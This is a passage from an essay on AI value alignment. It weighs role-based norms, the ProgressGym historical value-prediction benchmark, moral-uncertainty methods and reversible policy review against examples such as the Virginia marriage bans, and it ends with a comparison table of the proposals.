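Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to judge AI systems by the standards of their role, as people judge a tutor. A good tutor refuses to write a pupil's essay, even if she wants him to. They argue that preferences are a poor foundation because people construct them from deeper reasons and values, and do so differently in different situations. A reward function may still suit a narrow task where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. A general-purpose assistant should instead follow the ideal of a good assistant, and other systems should follow norms that suit their own jobs.

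A machine could follow norms agreed on by everyone with a stake in the system. People who disagree about abortion might all accept that a medical chatbot should describe the options accurately, mention the risks and keep the conversation private. They don't have to agree about what humanity should want, and different systems can follow different norms.

This would also change what developers ask their raters. A rater who opposes abortion might choose the answer that discourages it as better overall, yet admit that the other answer was more accurate. If the agreed norm is accuracy, developers should ask which answer is more accurate instead of which is better overall.

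The norms of a role come from existing institutions, however. In Virginia in 1958, a clerk who followed the norms of his job refused marriage licences to interracial couples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that those couples had a stake in the clerk's work and never agreed to the norm. But most white Virginians would not have agreed to the opposite norm, and without agreement the clerk would keep refusing. The proposal therefore works best where people already agree on a good deal, and it needs a separate argument about what to do when one side benefits from deadlock.

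Whoever defines the role and decides who has a stake in it has power over the result. For instance, a company could escape the norms that apply to advice by describing its product as a companion rather than an adviser. Mistakes are comparatively easy to correct, because people can renegotiate the norms for one job without reopening every moral question.

### Predicting where values are going

A machine could study how values have changed and try to anticipate the next change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built tools for testing this. They worry that systems trained on present-day preferences will preserve today's moral blind spots.

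Researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, they took two versions of Meta's Llama 3 language model, one much larger than the other, and trained them further on that century's texts. These 18 models stand in for people of the past. To compare values, the researchers asked the models 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and world views and condensed the answers into 19 scores.

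A system under test moves through the centuries and faces one of three tasks:

- *Follow*: it learns from each century's model in turn and tries to match that century's values.
- *Predict*: it learns in the same way, but scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries.
- *Co-evolve*: its answers also help to train the model that stands in for people. The score depends on whether that model's values then move towards those of later centuries.

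The co-evolving task simulates the feedback between chatbots and public opinion, so researchers can study that feedback without the danger of experimenting on a society.

Some systems only kept up with each century's values, while others extrapolated the trend. The simplest extrapolation method never scored highest. When the researchers trained systems with a separate reward function, more elaborate extrapolation did better on the prediction task, scoring 29.5 against 23.3 for the best system that only kept up. When they trained systems directly on the preferences, keeping up did slightly better, scoring 31.7 against 31.3 for the best extrapolation. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and they should be treated that way.

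The stand-ins are also imperfect. The researchers report that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and nearly all the texts are in English. Llama 3 had already learned from modern writing before it was trained on medieval texts, so the views it produces for the thirteenth century may be rather modern. For most of the period, few people could write, so the texts provide little evidence of what everyone else thought.

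The main difficulty is that a correct prediction doesn't justify what it predicts, and better data would not change that. American support for the death penalty fell by two points a year from 1953 to 1966, when it was 42%. Extending that trend would have put support at zero by 1987, but it later rose to 80%. Predicting the rise correctly would not have made the death penalty right. Similarly, if moral views were scored by how well they matched later opinion, a forecaster who foresaw in 1900 that sterilisation would become popular would have scored well by endorsing it.

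Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because they don't say in advance which direction progress takes. But two of their tasks reward closeness to the values of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. Their aim of learning the mechanics of moral progress is easier to defend. A system might learn, for example, that people tend to abandon practices that rest on false beliefs once the people harmed can object, and then look for such practices today. To train it, researchers would have to label which past changes came about that way and which came from conquest or fashion. They would need criteria for moral progress first, and whoever supplied the criteria and chose the texts could steer the result.

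Forecasts of moral opinion can also be self-fulfilling. If a popular chatbot predicted people's values in 2060, adopted them, and discussed them with millions of users, later agreement would be poor evidence that the forecast had been right.

### Acting without being sure

Since each method can fail, a developer might spread its confidence over several moral views instead of adopting one. Philosophers use the term *moral uncertainty* for not knowing which moral view is correct. A common proposal is to estimate how wrong an action would be under each view, multiply that by the probability that the view is correct, and choose the action with the lowest total.

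This can favour a small minority. Suppose that a crude system in 1958 took the 4% of Americans who approved of interracial marriage as a 4% probability that a ban on it was wrong. If a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm, and wrongly allowing the marriages does one unit, the expected costs are

keeping the ban: 0.04 × 100 = 4

lifting the ban: 0.96 × 1 = 0.96

The system would lift the ban against the wishes of nearly everyone. But if wrongly allowing the marriages does five units of harm, the expected harm of lifting the ban is 4.8 units, and the system keeps the ban. Many opponents in 1958 would have put the harm even higher. Much of the moral disagreement becomes a disagreement about which numbers to use, and a developer who takes those numbers from a survey is relying on public opinion again. Someone could also manipulate the result by inventing a view with enormous stakes, since even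 a tiny probability that it was true would outweigh everything else.

Another suggestion is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the probability that it is correct, and the delegates bargain. Delegates for a less probable view could then win on the issues that matter most to them by conceding others. This makes extreme claims less powerful, but someone still has to assign the probabilities.

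The case for keeping decisions reversible depends less on exact numbers. Suppose that a developer is 70% confident in a rule, which will do 10 units of good if it is right and 30 of harm if it is wrong. Adopting it permanently has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

If a review would catch a mistake early enough to limit the harm to 10 units, the value becomes

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

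So the developer should adopt the rule, but only with a review. Williams proposed that laws should expire unless legislators renew them. A chatbot's rules on contested subjects could likewise lapse after a fixed period unless a new panel, told how the old rules had worked, chose to keep them.

Some decisions rule out later correction. Yudkowsky points out that a machine that started by granting each person's wishes separately could never move to a collective decision about how those wishes should interact, whereas a collective procedure could later decide to leave individuals alone. Similarly, he would require more agreement before acting than before stopping. Repeated surveys need to include people the system has had little chance to influence.

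Keeping a policy reversible protects future decisions better than it protects people living under the policy now. A state could lift a marriage ban in any year, but a couple who died before it did so never married. A developer that always waits for more agreement leaves existing practice in place, which can be a greater wrong than acting sooner.

| Proposal | Could it depart from an earlier majority? | Does it avoid favouring existing institutions? | Who could manipulate it? | Can people correct it? |
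|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | Yes, where the majority relied on factual errors | Only where institutions keep people ignorant | Whoever selects the facts | Yes, if they can learn the facts and answer again |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yes, if it worked | Only if reflection overcomes upbringing | Whoever writes the starting procedure | In theory, but nobody can check the result |
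| Deliberative polls | Sometimes, if new evidence changes minds | Partly | Moderators and authors of briefings | Yes, by repeating the poll |
| Moral graph | Yes, if most people recognise a minority's value as wiser | Partly | Whoever writes the stories, or organised participants | Yes, critics can trace and challenge each judgment |
| Agreed norms for each role | Only if those affected can break a deadlock | Weakly, since institutions define many roles | Whoever defines the role and who has a stake | Yes, one role at a time |
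| Extrapolated trends | Yes, but not necessarily for good reasons | No | Whoever chooses the texts and the measure of progress | Only if the forecast has not shaped later opinion |
| Moral uncertainty with regular review | Yes, if the stakes are high enough | Depends on where the probabilities come from | Whoever sets the probabilities and stakes | Yes, while reviewers remain independent |
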